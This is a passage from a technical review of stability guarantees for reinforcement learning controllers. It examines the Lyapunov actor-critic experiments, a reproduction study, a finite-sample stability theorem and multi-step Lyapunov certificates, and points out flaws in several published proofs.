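Longer recordings would reveal the problem in this example. If each run lasted three steps or more, the growing states would outweigh the shrinking ones and the constraint would fail. But if the simulator ended a run whenever the state left the interval, every diverging run would stop after one step, and the constraint would hold however long the other runs continued. CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, also ends an episode when the cart or pole goes past a limit. It assigns a cost of 100 when this happens, which gives these transitions more weight than they have in the example.

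### What the experiments measured

Han and colleagues tested LAC on simulated tasks of three kinds:

- CartPole and FetchReach, in which a robot arm has to reach a random goal.
- HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Minitaur, in which robots have to move at 1 metre per second.
- GRN and CompGRN, in which light signals control a network of genes so that the concentration of a protein follows a reference curve.

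They used the discounted target for the three speed tasks and the short sum with N = 5 for the others.

LAC was compared mainly with soft actor-critic (SAC), from which it takes its entropy constraint. Another baseline was an adapted version of safe proximal policy optimisation (SPPO), a method for problems with safety constraints. The CartPole comparison also included a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller computed from a model of the system.

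LAC, SAC and SPPO each had ten training runs per task, starting from different random initialisations. LAC reached a good solution in every run. SAC achieved similar costs on CartPole, HalfCheetah, FetchReach and Swimmer, but did worse on Minitaur and sometimes failed on the gene networks.

To test stability directly, trained policies were run on the two gene networks from 20 random initial states. All the LAC trajectories approached the reference, while SAC trajectories diverged or kept oscillating around it. This is good evidence that LAC worked better there, but 20 successes leave considerable uncertainty about whether it would succeed from other starts. Even if LAC failed from 14 per cent of starts, about 5 per cent of samples of this size would contain no failures.

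The robustness tests changed the system after training. In CartPole, they varied the length of the pole. In GRN, they changed the strength of gene expression and a binding constant, and added noise that had been absent from training. LAC still tracked closely, while SAC failed in all the altered systems. LAC also followed reference curves that were not used in training, including faster and slower oscillations and constant levels. SAC failed on some of these curves, and its results varied more between runs.

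Another set of tests used repeated disturbances of several sizes, with 100 trials at each size. In CartPole, the disturbances were pushes of 80 to 150 newtons against the controller's force, which was limited to 20 newtons. LAC let the pole fall less often than SAC or LQR did. LAC also had clearly lower costs than SAC on GRN, Swimmer and Minitaur. On HalfCheetah, LAC and SAC were similar under small disturbances, but LAC was more reliable under large ones. On FetchReach, both coped with every disturbance. SPPO could withstand hardly any disturbances. Staa suggests that LAC and SAC did not differ on FetchReach because a built-in position controller already corrects for disturbances.

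Before the robustness tests, Han and colleagues removed the SAC policies that had failed to converge. This favours SAC, so failed SAC runs do not explain LAC's lead. Because the tests compare LAC only with successful SAC policies, they do not measure how often SAC training succeeds.

These results support a claim about robustness under the disturbances tested, but they do not follow from the theorem. The theorem covers one fixed closed loop, and a longer pole or a different gene network produces another loop. The theorem also cannot apply where persistent disturbances keep the cost positive. The paper leaves quantifying the robustness that stability provides to future work.

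Some of LAC's advantage over SAC may come from its critic's shorter horizon. In the comparison on CartPole and the gene networks, LAC had the five-step critic while SAC used an unlimited horizon. Another of the paper's CartPole experiments compared LAC critics trained with horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps and with the discounted total, using a single push to test robustness. The final costs were similar, but robustness decreased as the horizon grew. The theorem does not distinguish between these choices, so the stability condition alone cannot explain the difference.

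Staa also found that, in the original setup, LAC made 80 updates per 100 steps of experience while SAC made 50, and that LAC's critic had an extra layer. Adding such a layer to SAC's critic reduced SAC's mean cost from 518 to 228 on GRN and from 3,685 to 653 on CompGRN. LAC's costs were still lower, at about 120 on both tasks with α₃ = 1. Each SAC mean covers only five training runs with widely varying results, so the size of the layer's effect is uncertain. On FetchReach, the wider of two critics with the extra layer raised SAC's cost from 5.3 to 14.0.

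### The Delft reproduction

Staa planned to test LAC on a simulated Panda robot arm controlled through joint torques, without a position controller to absorb disturbances. Discrepancies between the 2020 paper and its code took up much of the time, and computing power was short, so Staa never ran the robot-arm experiment. The thesis became a reproduction study on CartPole, FetchReach and the two gene networks.

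The most important discrepancy was in α₃, which is 1.0 in the paper and 0.1 in the code. The horizon N is 5 in the paper and 2 in the code. Staa kept N at 5 and trained LAC with values of α₃ from 0.1 to 1.5, five times for each value. The table gives mean final values, and lower costs are better.

| Task | λ at α₃ = 0.1 | Cost at α₃ = 0.1 | λ at α₃ = 1 | Cost at α₃ = 1 | Cost of SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
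| CartPole | below 0.000001 | 32.3 | 1.00 | 33.6 | 36.4 |
| FetchReach | 0.0002 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 5.27 |
| GRN | 0.23 | 724 | 1.00 | 120 | 518 |
| CompGRN | 0.0008 | 2,741 | 1.00 | 123 | 3,685 |

On CompGRN, only α₃ = 0.1 brought λ near zero, and it produced the worst tracking. Five more training runs confirmed this. The best of the ten runs at α₃ = 0.1 had a cost of 457, while the worst of ten at α₃ = 1 had a cost of 186. No value of α₃ gave both a λ near zero and a low cost, although Han and colleagues had reported both. Staa obtained a similar pattern with the original code, so an error in the reimplementation is unlikely.

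This is probably because of the actor's update, in which λ multiplies the only term that lowers L. When the constraint is easy to satisfy, λ soon falls to near zero and the update no longer pushes the actor to track the reference. A demanding constraint keeps λ at its upper limit, and LAC then behaves much like an ordinary actor-critic method that minimises cost. However, CartPole and FetchReach had low costs even with λ near zero. A λ near zero can therefore occur with either good or bad control, so it is a poor test of stability.

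Staa attributes a high final λ mainly to insufficient training, and longer training did bring λ down on GRN. But for the short-horizon critic there is a more basic obstacle at α₃ = 1. Suppose that L_c equals the recorded sum c_t + … + c_{t+5} exactly and that the actor repeats the stored actions. Moving forward one step removes c_t from the sum and adds c_{t+6}, so the constraint becomes

mean of c_{t+6} ≤ (1 − α₃) × mean of c_t.

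At α₃ = 0.1, the cost six steps later must be at least 10 per cent lower on average, and at α₃ = 1 it must be zero.

If we add these changes over an episode, all the costs cancel except the first six and the six just after the end of the sum. The constraint then requires the first six to exceed the later six by at least α₃ times the episode's total cost. In effect, it tests whether most of the cost occurs early. FetchReach comes closest to this pattern, since its total cost over 200 steps is below 1 and probably arises mostly while the arm is moving to its goal. On FetchReach, λ also fell below 0.1 at α₃ = 1.2, a value at which positive costs cannot satisfy the inequality above. The constraint must have appeared satisfied there because of critic error or because the actor's present actions differed from the stored ones.

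The thesis supports the finding that LAC can achieve lower costs than SAC, especially on the gene networks. Staa also concludes that the study confirms LAC's stability improvements, but did not repeat the original tests of stability, robustness and generalisation.

### How later work describes the guarantee

Some descriptions of LAC go beyond the original claims. Han and colleagues wrote that their controllers recover from disturbances "to a certain extent". In the introduction to the thesis, Staa writes that LAC ensures policies "remain stable even in the presence of disturbances and uncertainties". The description of the accompanying software, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Learning Control*, presents its algorithms as able to "guarantee stability and robustness". The software builds on LAC and requires a cost that is positive away from the target, but such a cost does not replace the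 missing evidence about the closed loop.

The abstract of *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) makes a more cautious claim, that its framework "helps maintain" safety and stability. The method combines a Lyapunov constraint with barrier constraints, which are meant to keep the state within a safe set, and builds both from replay-buffer samples. The two kinds of constraint can conflict, so a backup controller takes over when the learned one cannot satisfy both.

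## The finite-sample theorem of Han and colleagues (2026)

Han and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their 2020 theorem relies on an infinite amount of data. Its averaged inequality applies to an endless run, whereas an experiment produces M runs of T steps each. Their new theorem is meant to derive a lower bound on the probability that the closed loop is stable from those finite runs. However, two of its conditions contradict each other, so no set of runs can meet both.

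### Setting and statement

The cost is the squared distance from the target, clipped at a ceiling C, so c(s) = min(‖s‖², C). The policy chooses from a finite set of actions. The aim is mean-square stability from every start within some distance of the target. As in 2020, L must lie between α₁c and α₂c. The quantity to measure at each step is

Δₜ = L(sₜ₊₁) − L(sₜ) + α₃c(sₜ),

which is negative when L falls by more than α₃ times the cost.

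The theorem keeps the 2020 assumptions about the stationary distribution q and the starting states, and adds one about speed. Let dₜ be the distance between the distribution of sₜ and q, on a scale where 0 means that the two are identical and 2 that they do not overlap at all. The new assumption is that

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ 2T^γ for every T,

where γ is a constant between zero and one. A small γ means that the loop settles quickly into its long-run behaviour. This γ is a mixing exponent and not a discount factor, although the paper uses the same letter for both.

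The preprint states the theorem as follows. Suppose that, for some positive ε and α₃,

- the average of Δₜ over all M × T recorded steps is at most −ε,
- T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C.

Then the loop is mean-square stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂)²), where b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C.

The number ε is the margin by which the runs pass the test. In the abstract of the journal version, published in *Automatica*, Han and colleagues make the same general claim that the probability increases with the number and length of the runs and converges to one. They present this as model-free stability analysis with finite data.

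### Finite-time error and sampling error

In the proof, Han and colleagues try to infer from the average over the runs that the mean of Δ over the stationary distribution is at most zero, which is the 2020 inequality. The two averages differ because there are only M runs and each stops after T steps.

The speed assumption limits the finite-time error. The expected value of Δ from any state is at most b₁ in magnitude, so replacing the distribution at step t with q changes the mean of Δ by at most b₁dₜ. Averaged over T steps, this change is at most 2b₁T^(γ−1), a bound that shrinks as T grows.

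For the sampling error, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that the average of independent numbers from a limited range falls far from its expected value. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so the proof treats the average of Δ over each run as a single number. These numbers lie in a range of width b₂. The probability that their average over M runs is at least β below its expected value is therefore at most

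exp(−2Mβ²/b₂²).

Longer runs do not improve this bound.

The theorem's formula comes from setting β = ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1), the part of the margin left after subtracting the finite-time error. Hoeffding's inequality requires β to be at least zero, so ε must be at least 2b₁T^(γ−1). The theorem's length condition guarantees only that ε is at least b₁T^(γ−1), which is half the required value.

### Why the two conditions exclude each other

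As in the 2020 proof, the changes in L telescope. The average of Δ over one run is

(L(s_{T+1}) − L(s₁))/T + α₃ × (mean cost over the run).

Neither L nor the cost can be negative, and L(s₁) is at most α₂C. The average for a run therefore cannot be lower than −α₂C/T, and neither can the average over M runs. So the measured margin satisfies

ε ≤ α₂C/T.

The length condition, solved for ε, requires

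ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)C × T^(γ−1) = (α₂ + α₃)C × T^γ/T.

The required margin is (1 + α₃/α₂)T^γ times the largest reachable margin. Since α₃ is positive and T^γ is at least one, the required margin is always larger. This ratio does not depend on the ceiling C, and it grows with longer runs.

The paper's CartPole experiment uses T = 250, C = 1,000 and α₃ = 0.005. Its L includes the term 0.01c, so α₂ is at least 0.01. The table uses α₂ = 0.01 and shows how the two limits change with run length.

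| Steps per run | Largest reachable ε | Required ε as γ approaches 0 | Required ε at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| 2,500 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| 150,000 | 0.000067 | 0.0001 | 0.039 |

The paper sets the margin ε to 0.0001. The length condition then requires more than 150,000 steps per run, but runs that long allow no margin above 0.000067. A larger α₂ raises both limits, but they still cannot both be met.

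Tighter error bounds would not fix the theorem, because its strategy conflicts with the stationarity argument that applied in 2020. The mean change in L over the stationary distribution is zero, so the mean of Δ equals α₃ times the long-run cost, which is never negative, even for a stable loop. The theorem requires a measured average so far below zero that the finite-time and sampling errors together could not explain it if the true value were positive. Only an unlucky sample could produce such a measurement, whether or not the loop is stable. Telescoping rules out even that sample, because its limit applies to every individual run.

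The number of runs would also be a problem. Even if there were no finite-time error and the runs achieved the full margin of 0.04, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 585,000 runs for 95 per cent confidence. The experiment uses 20 per update. The requirement is so large mainly because the ceiling C makes b₂ equal to 25, more than 600 times the margin. Han and colleagues note that a larger ceiling loosens the bound but gives the controller more informative costs far from the target.

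The formula has another fault, which can hide all this from someone who only inserts numbers. If ε meets the length condition but is below 2b₁T^(γ−1), the difference in the formula is negative, and squaring it removes the sign. With the settings above and M = 20, a margin that just meets the length condition gives a stated probability of 6 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 99 per cent at γ = 0.9. The loop that settles more slowly gets the higher probability, although Hoeffding's inequality supports neither figure.

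The paper also plots the bound for CartPole against M and T, and reports that the bound rises sharply once T meets the length condition. That interpretation requires the margin to remain achievable as T grows, but the largest possible margin falls in proportion to 1/T.

### Convergence to a point and the speed assumption

The speed assumption also excludes most loops that the theorem is supposed to certify. One example is s′ = 0.5s with starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1. The state approaches zero, so q has all its probability at zero. At every finite time, however, the state has probability zero of being exactly zero, so its distribution never overlaps with q and dₜ is 2 at every step. The sum over T steps is therefore 2T, which exceeds 2T^γ for every γ below one once T is at least 2.

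The same happens whenever a loop with continuously distributed states approaches a single target without reaching it. The assumption can hold if the probability that the loop has reached the target exactly tends to one. It also holds for s′ = 0.5s + w with Gaussian noise w, where the state's distribution spreads over the whole line and converges quickly to q, but that loop is not mean-square stable.

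Han and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that reinforcement learning theorists often assume exponential convergence to the stationary distribution, a stronger requirement. The assumption is reasonable for many stochastic systems, but it does not suit convergence to a point when distance is measured by overlap. If distance were instead measured by how far probability has to move, s′ = 0.5s would count as converging, but the finite-time step would also need a limit on how quickly L and its expected next value vary between nearby states.

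Even where the assumption holds, an experimenter cannot determine γ from the M runs alone, because it depends on the distribution at every time and on the unknown long-run distribution. The paper's list of settings does not give its value either. The 0.995 listed under that letter is the discount factor used to train L. Checking the length condition therefore requires outside knowledge of the system.

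Clipping the cost also leaves a gap between what the theorem's argument could prove and what the theorem claims. Convergence of the mean clipped cost to zero implies mean-square stability if the states stay in a bounded region, but not in general. In the earlier example, the state at step n is at distance n from the target with probability 1/n², and otherwise at the target. Its mean clipped cost is at most C/n², which tends to zero, but its mean squared distance stays at 1.

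### What a confidence figure would mean

Once the system and the policy are fixed, the closed loop is either stable or not, and only the set of recorded runs varies. So even if a valid test of some property of the loop replaced the theorem, the percentage attached to the test would not be the probability that a particular loop has that property. Han and colleagues nevertheless pose their problem as finding a policy for which stability itself has at least a given probability.

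In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems from Input-Output Data*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) check controllers with a Bayesian method and describe confidence in terms of repetition. If someone repeated the validation many times, the stated bound would hold in at least the stated fraction of cases. They also assign a probability to the system's behaviour. This requires a prior distribution over the possible systems, which they update with data, and Han and colleagues have no such prior.

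When few candidate policies are stable, most of those that pass a test can be unstable, even if the test rarely passes an unstable policy. For example, if 10 of 1,000 policies stabilise the system, and a test passes all 10 and, by chance, 5 per cent of the others, then about 60 policies pass and about 50 of them are unstable.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the policy, L and α₃ to be fixed before the runs are drawn. If training has adjusted them to lower the average of Δ on certain runs, that average is no longer a fair estimate of the average on new runs. The algorithm of Han and colleagues also checks its condition after every update and stops when some α₃ satisfies it, so a false pass becomes more likely as the checks accumulate. If each check of an unstable policy had a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the probability of at least one in 100 independent checks would be above 99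 per cent.

Freezing the policy and then collecting new runs solves the first problem. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) fix the policy, sample test episodes independently, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to bound two averages: the share of the neural network's proposals that the controller applies and the difference in cost from a conventional controller. They prove convergence separately, using known dynamics and a backup plan.

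To handle repeated attempts, Lefringhausen and colleagues generate a new validation set each time and divide the permitted error among the attempts. If the total permitted error is 5 per cent and there are at most 100 attempts, each attempt is allowed 0.05 per cent. Their validation runs come from simulations of sampled models, so extra runs are easy to generate. On a physical system, every new set of runs takes time and wears the equipment.

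The training runs can be reused with a different bound. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) fits a certificate to trajectories and adds a term to the bound for the complexity of the class of functions the certificate is chosen from. A flexible class can fit chance patterns in the sample, so it needs more data for the same assurance. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses the related scenario approach to bound the probability that a new trajectory violates a learned certificate, with a confidence over the random draw of training trajectories.

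### L-REINFORCE

Han and colleagues build their training method, L-REINFORCE, on REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm. REINFORCE runs the current policy, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions followed by low costs more probable. The update multiplies the gradient of log π(aₜ|sₜ) by the sum of the later costs in the run.

L-REINFORCE lowers the expected average of Δ instead. Because the intermediate values of L cancel, the multiplier becomes

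(1/T) × [α₃(c(sₜ₊₁) + … + c(s_T)) + L(s_{T+1})].

The preprint's statement of this gradient omits α₃, but the proof includes it. So L affects the policy only through its value at the end of the run, which acts as a final cost.

Han and colleagues point out that if L is the cost itself and α₃ is 1, the update is the same as that of REINFORCE, apart from the factor 1/T and one more cost at the end of the sum. They infer that REINFORCE already moves a policy towards a stabilising solution but lacks a condition for determining when it has found one. The equivalence also means that, with this choice of L, the Lyapunov condition gives the actor no information beyond the total cost.

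Their actual choice of L is

L(s) = (f(s) − f(0))² + 0.01c(s),

where f is a neural network. This makes L zero at the target and at least 0.01c elsewhere. Near the target the upper bound also holds, because the output of such a network changes at a limited rate. Far away it may fail, since c stops at its ceiling while f can keep growing.

Training moves f towards the discounted sum of future costs, with 10 subtracted from each cost. The subtraction lowers this sum by the same amount at every state, so it cancels in f(s) − f(0) if f is accurate. L is then roughly the square of the extra future cost of starting at s instead of at the target.

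The squared term in L can dominate the update. If a run ends in a state whose future cost exceeds the target's by 10, L is at least 100 there, whereas 250 steps at a cost of 1 add only 1.25 after multiplication by α₃. L-REINFORCE may therefore differ from REINFORCE mainly in how strongly it penalises runs that end in states with high future cost, which could help with control whether or not L is a Lyapunov function.

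In each training cycle, the algorithm collects 20 runs of 250 steps, then updates the policy and f. It stops when the average of Δ is below −ε. With the listed values, the mean fall in L from the start to the end of a run must exceed 0.005 times the run's total cost by more than 0.025. This is a sensible check that runs end in better states than they began in, but it covers only those 250 steps.

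### The CartPole experiment

The only experiment is on CartPole, where the cart's target is the centre of the track. The available forces are −10, 0 and 10 newtons. The cart starts up to 1 metre from the centre, and the other three state variables start within 0.05 of zero. During training, an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) or after 500 steps. The evaluation after training does not apply this rule.

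These starting states make the theorem's margin even harder to reach. Their squared distance from the target is at most about 1, far below the ceiling of 1,000, so the largest possible margin is about α₂/250. The margin can reach the stopping value of 0.0001 if α₂ is at least about 0.025. But at α₂ ≈ 0.025, the length condition requires a margin above 0.12, which is 1,200 times the stopping value.

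The paper compares the two algorithms by plotting the cart's position and the pole's angle from several starting positions. L-REINFORCE brings the cart to the centre and keeps the pole upright. With REINFORCE, the position does not settle and the angle oscillates. The paper gives neither success rates nor the number of training runs for each algorithm, so the plots do not show how reliable the difference is.

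The algorithms also use different cost functions. REINFORCE's cost is described in the experiment as the distance from the target, while L-REINFORCE uses the clipped squared distance. Both use the same number and length of runs per update, and the authors tuned REINFORCE's learning rate. To isolate the effect of the Lyapunov condition, the experiment would also need to match the costs and add a final penalty to REINFORCE.

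The plotted trajectories also cannot show convergence to the exact target. With zero force, a slightly tilted pole generally falls further, and the other two forces are pushes of fixed size. Apart from exceptional starting states, a controller limited to these three forces can at best keep the system moving within a small range around the target. This balancing is useful, but closer to ultimate boundedness than to the mean-square stability in the theorem.

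## Discounted value functions as Lyapunov candidates

Many Lyapunov critics learn a discounted sum of future costs. LAC uses this target for its speed tasks, and L-REINFORCE trains its network f towards a similar sum. Let J(s) be the exact discounted cost of following a fixed policy from s in a deterministic closed loop. J is never negative and is zero at an equilibrium with zero cost. But discounting can make J rise from one state to the next, so a critic may fail as a Lyapunov function even if it learns its target perfectly.

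### Why discounting can make the value rise

Rearranging the Bellman equation, J(s) = c(s) + γJ(s′), which underlies an ordinary critic's updates, gives

J(s′) − J(s) = −c(s) + (1 − γ)J(s′).

The first term is the cost just incurred, which drops out of the sum. The second term appears because each remaining cost is one step closer and is therefore discounted less. Without discounting, the second term is zero and J falls by exactly the cost incurred.

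With discounting, J falls only if c(s) is greater than (1 − γ)J(s). This quantity is a weighted mean of the present and future costs, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ on the cost k steps ahead. J therefore rises wherever the expensive part of a trajectory still lies ahead. Suppose a trajectory incurs costs of 1, 1 and 100 and then stays at the target:

| Step | Cost | J at γ = 0.9 | J at γ = 0.995 | Undiscounted total |
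|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82.9 | 101.0 | 102 |
| 1 | 1 | 91.0 | 100.5 | 101 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9, J rises twice before it falls. A discount factor closer to one removes these rises in this example, but J must rise for every γ below one at a state with zero cost now and positive cost later, as when HalfCheetah passes through its target speed.

*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a similar condition for noisy continuous-time systems. The value function serves as a Lyapunov function if, far from the target, the running cost sufficiently exceeds the discounted value. Designers can also choose the cost to promote stability. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost based on a control Lyapunov function, which some available action can always lower, and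 derives conditions under which the optimal policy is exponentially stable near the target.

### An optimal policy that does not stabilise

Discounting also changes which policy is optimal. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) studies the stability of policies that are optimal under discounting. One of its examples is the system x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², where u is the action. Without control, the state doubles at every step.

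The optimal value function has the form J = px². Minimising x² + u² + γp(2x + u)² over u gives the closed loop

x′ = Fx, with F = 2/(1 + γp),

where p solves p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp). The state shrinks only if γp is greater than 1. At the boundary, where γp = 1, the equation gives p = 3 and hence γ = 1/3.

| γ | Closed-loop factor F | p | Factor by which J changes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
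| 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 4.06 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 4.24 | 0.15 |

At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy lets the state grow by 38 per cent per step, because control adds to the cost immediately and later growth counts for little. J rises along every trajectory except the one that starts at zero. The total discounted cost stays finite because the discount weights shrink faster than the costs grow. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a finite discounted cost is equivalent to stability of the loop with each step multiplied by √γ. Here that scaled loop multiplies the state by √0.2 × 1.38 = 0.62 per step, so it is stable even though the real loop diverges.

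In this example, J is proportional to x², so it falls at every state whenever the loop is stable. J is therefore a Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3, but the classical certificate of Postoyan and colleagues, as Long and colleagues restate it, requires γ above 0.8090. This certificate adds a quadratic term to J, which standard optimisation software can find by solving linear matrix inequalities.

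The gap comes from approximations in the test. In this example, the test gives its best bound as the added term shrinks to zero. In that limit, it uses only the x² part of the cost and replaces J with the larger undiscounted value, 4.24x². It requires 4.24(1 − γ)/γ to be less than 1, which gives the bound γ > 0.8090. At γ = 0.8 the test just fails, even though J falls by 78 per cent at every step.

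For general nonlinear systems, Postoyan and colleagues prove semiglobal practical stability under assumptions about controllability and about how well the cost reflects distance from the target. For any bounded set of starting states and any tolerance around the target, trajectories from that set end up within the tolerance if γ is close enough to one. Convergence to the target itself requires stronger assumptions. For systems with random disturbances, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of recurrence, in which the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target. All these results concern optimal policies.

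### A stable loop whose value still rises

With more than one state variable, J can rise even when the loop is stable. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional linear example with a quadratic cost, in which the optimal loop is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable between 0.02 and 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

At γ = 0, the optimal policy is to apply no control, because only the immediate cost counts and any action increases it. The uncontrolled system is stable, but its first state variable strongly drives the second. From (1, 0) the state moves to (−0.97, 3.88), and J rises from 2 to 47 before the trajectory converges.

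J falls at every state only when γ is at least 0.97. For γ between 0.12 and 0.97, the loop is stable but its exact value function is not a Lyapunov function. De Brusse and colleagues use the value function to derive another sufficient condition for stability. This condition does not require J to fall, and it certifies stability for γ of 0.30 and above.

They also prove that the loop is stable exactly when adding some quadratic term to γJ produces a Lyapunov function. For a stable linear loop, such a term always exists, because subtracting γJ from any quadratic Lyapunov function gives one. The theorem therefore does not show that J contributes anything to the certificate.

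### Allowing several steps for the decrease

Long and colleagues combine a correction to J with a weaker decrease condition. Let s₁, s₂, …, s_M be the next M states after s. A function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere is a generalised Lyapunov function if, at every state except the target,

(σ₁V(s₁) + σ₂V(s₂) + … + σ_M V(s_M))/M < V(s).

The weights σ are non-negative, have a mean of at least 1, and may depend on s. If V were at least V(s) at all M future states, the left side would also be at least V(s), so the condition requires V to be lower than V(s) at one or more of them. Conversely, if V is lower at any one of them, putting all the weight there satisfies the condition. With freely chosen weights, the condition therefore means that V falls below V(s) at least once within M steps.

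Their theorem states that the target is then asymptotically stable if the policy is Lipschitz continuous. The proof constructs a sequence of states along the trajectory from s, each at most M steps after the previous one, along which V decreases and tends to zero. Lipschitz continuity limits how far the state can stray between them. The printed proof assumes that the distance from the target also decreases at each state in the sequence. This does not follow from the decrease in V, but an argument using small sublevel sets closes the gap near the target.

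The earlier loop x′ = 2y, y′ = 0 illustrates the definition. V = x² + y² can rise for one step before it drops to zero, so it is not an ordinary Lyapunov function. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, however, the weighted mean of V over the next two steps is 0.8y², which is less than x² + y² at every state except the target. V is therefore a generalised Lyapunov function.

When the weights are constant, an ordinary Lyapunov function is easy to build. For two steps it is

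W(s) = V(s) + (σ₂/2)V(s₁).

In the example, W = x² + 4.2y², and its value at the next state is 4y², which is lower everywhere except at the target. The multi-step condition lets a simpler V certify stability, but it does not make more loops stable. Long and colleagues propose a different sum, which multiplies V(s₁) by a number below both σ₁/2 and σ₂/2. That sum fails here because its multiplier must be below 0.2, so its value at (0, 1) is below 1.8 and rises to 4 at the next state.

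### The two-step bound for linear systems

For linear systems, Long and colleagues extend the matrix test to several steps. They report that, in Postoyan and colleagues' example, using two steps with weights of 1.54 and 0.46 lowers the required γ from 0.8090 to 0.6229. Using more steps brings the reported bound closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

But the conditions in the printed theorem are too weak to support these bounds. They contain a matrix S₂ for the second step but don't limit its size, and the bound on γ improves as S₂ grows. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8 and a large S₂, all the conditions hold and the bound is about 0.08. The theorem would then certify the loop as stable at γ = 0.2, even though the state grows by 38 per cent per step there. The proof requires S₂ to have the opposite sign in one inequality, and with that sign the reported weights no longer give 0.6229.

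The loop in this example is still stable at γ = 0.6229, since that is above 1/3. The error also does not affect the definition of a generalised Lyapunov function or the nonlinear theorem, on which the rest of the work relies.

### Policies tested at sampled states

For a trained reinforcement learning policy, Long and colleagues use

V(s) = |J(s) − J(0)| + |φ(s) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖s‖².

Here J is the learned value function and φ is a neural network called the residual. Subtracting the values at the origin makes V equal zero at the target, and the last term makes it positive elsewhere. A second network outputs the weights σ for each state. The policy stays fixed while the two networks train on simulated trajectories of M steps. Their loss penalises every sampled state at which the weighted mean of future V exceeds 0.98V(s). Since the trajectories come from the current policy, they contain none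 of the stale transitions that a replay buffer can hold.

The two benchmarks are swing-up tasks, in which the controller must swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. In the first, the motor's maximum torque is a fifth of the largest torque from gravity, so the controller has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. In the second, the pendulum hangs from a moving cart.

| Task | Training methods for the policies | M | Test states | States that passed |
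|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model, are alternatives to SAC. Long and colleagues left the PPO policy out of the second task because it failed from some starting states.

Long and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "successfully certifies the stability of RL policies" on these benchmarks. But the tests covered only sampled states, and no solver checked the states in between. If the test states are independent random draws, 10,000 passes with no failures give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of states violate the condition. A million passes lower that bound to about 0.0003 per cent, but even such a small fraction can contain a second equilibrium.

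In the pendulum task, any policy that responds continuously to the pendulum's position and speed must have at least one starting state from which the pendulum never settles upright. The starting states at rest, one for each angle, form a closed ring around the state space. The closed-loop dynamics move this ring continuously, so it still winds once around at every later time. If every start settled near the upright position, the whole ring would eventually lie there and could no longer wind around. A test of 10,000 random starting states can easily miss the ones that fail.

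Long and colleagues also exclude a ball around the target from training and testing, because trained policies often settle near the target instead of exactly at it. The ball's radius is 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole. Even if the condition held at every state outside the ball, it would show only that the system keeps returning to the ball. Proving asymptotic stability would require a separate argument for the states inside.

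The results are still useful, because a function that falls within 15 steps from all 10,000 sampled states summarises the policy's behaviour better than a few successful runs do. But the results do not show how much the value function contributes to V, since φ could supply most of it. Comparing V with a version trained without J would test this.

### Controllers verified by a solver

Long and colleagues verified a different set of controllers with α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs of neural networks. They trained these controllers and their Lyapunov functions together, using known equations of motion. They did not use SAC or PPO to train the controllers, and the Lyapunov functions do not contain a value function.

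The solver checked every state in a box. For each state with V below a threshold ρ, the weighted decrease had to hold and the next M states had to remain in the box. The weights were fixed numbers chosen by grid search, because verifying learned weights that vary with the state is still too hard for the available tools.

Under this condition, a trajectory can temporarily leave the sublevel set V ≤ ρ, but it must return within M steps with V reduced by at least a fixed fraction. The whole sublevel set therefore lies in the region of attraction. The table gives the set's volume for each M.

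| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

Increasing M from one step to three roughly doubles the certified volume for the pendulum and adds about 10 per cent for each of the other systems. At M = 3, the region fills about 16 per cent of the pendulum's box, two thirds of the vehicle's and 4 per cent of the quadrotor's. The volumes are estimated from a million random points, repeated ten times, but the decrease within each region is verified. Verification takes longer as M grows because the solver has to bound more future states. Each M has its own trained controller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the multi-step certificate for a fixed controller.

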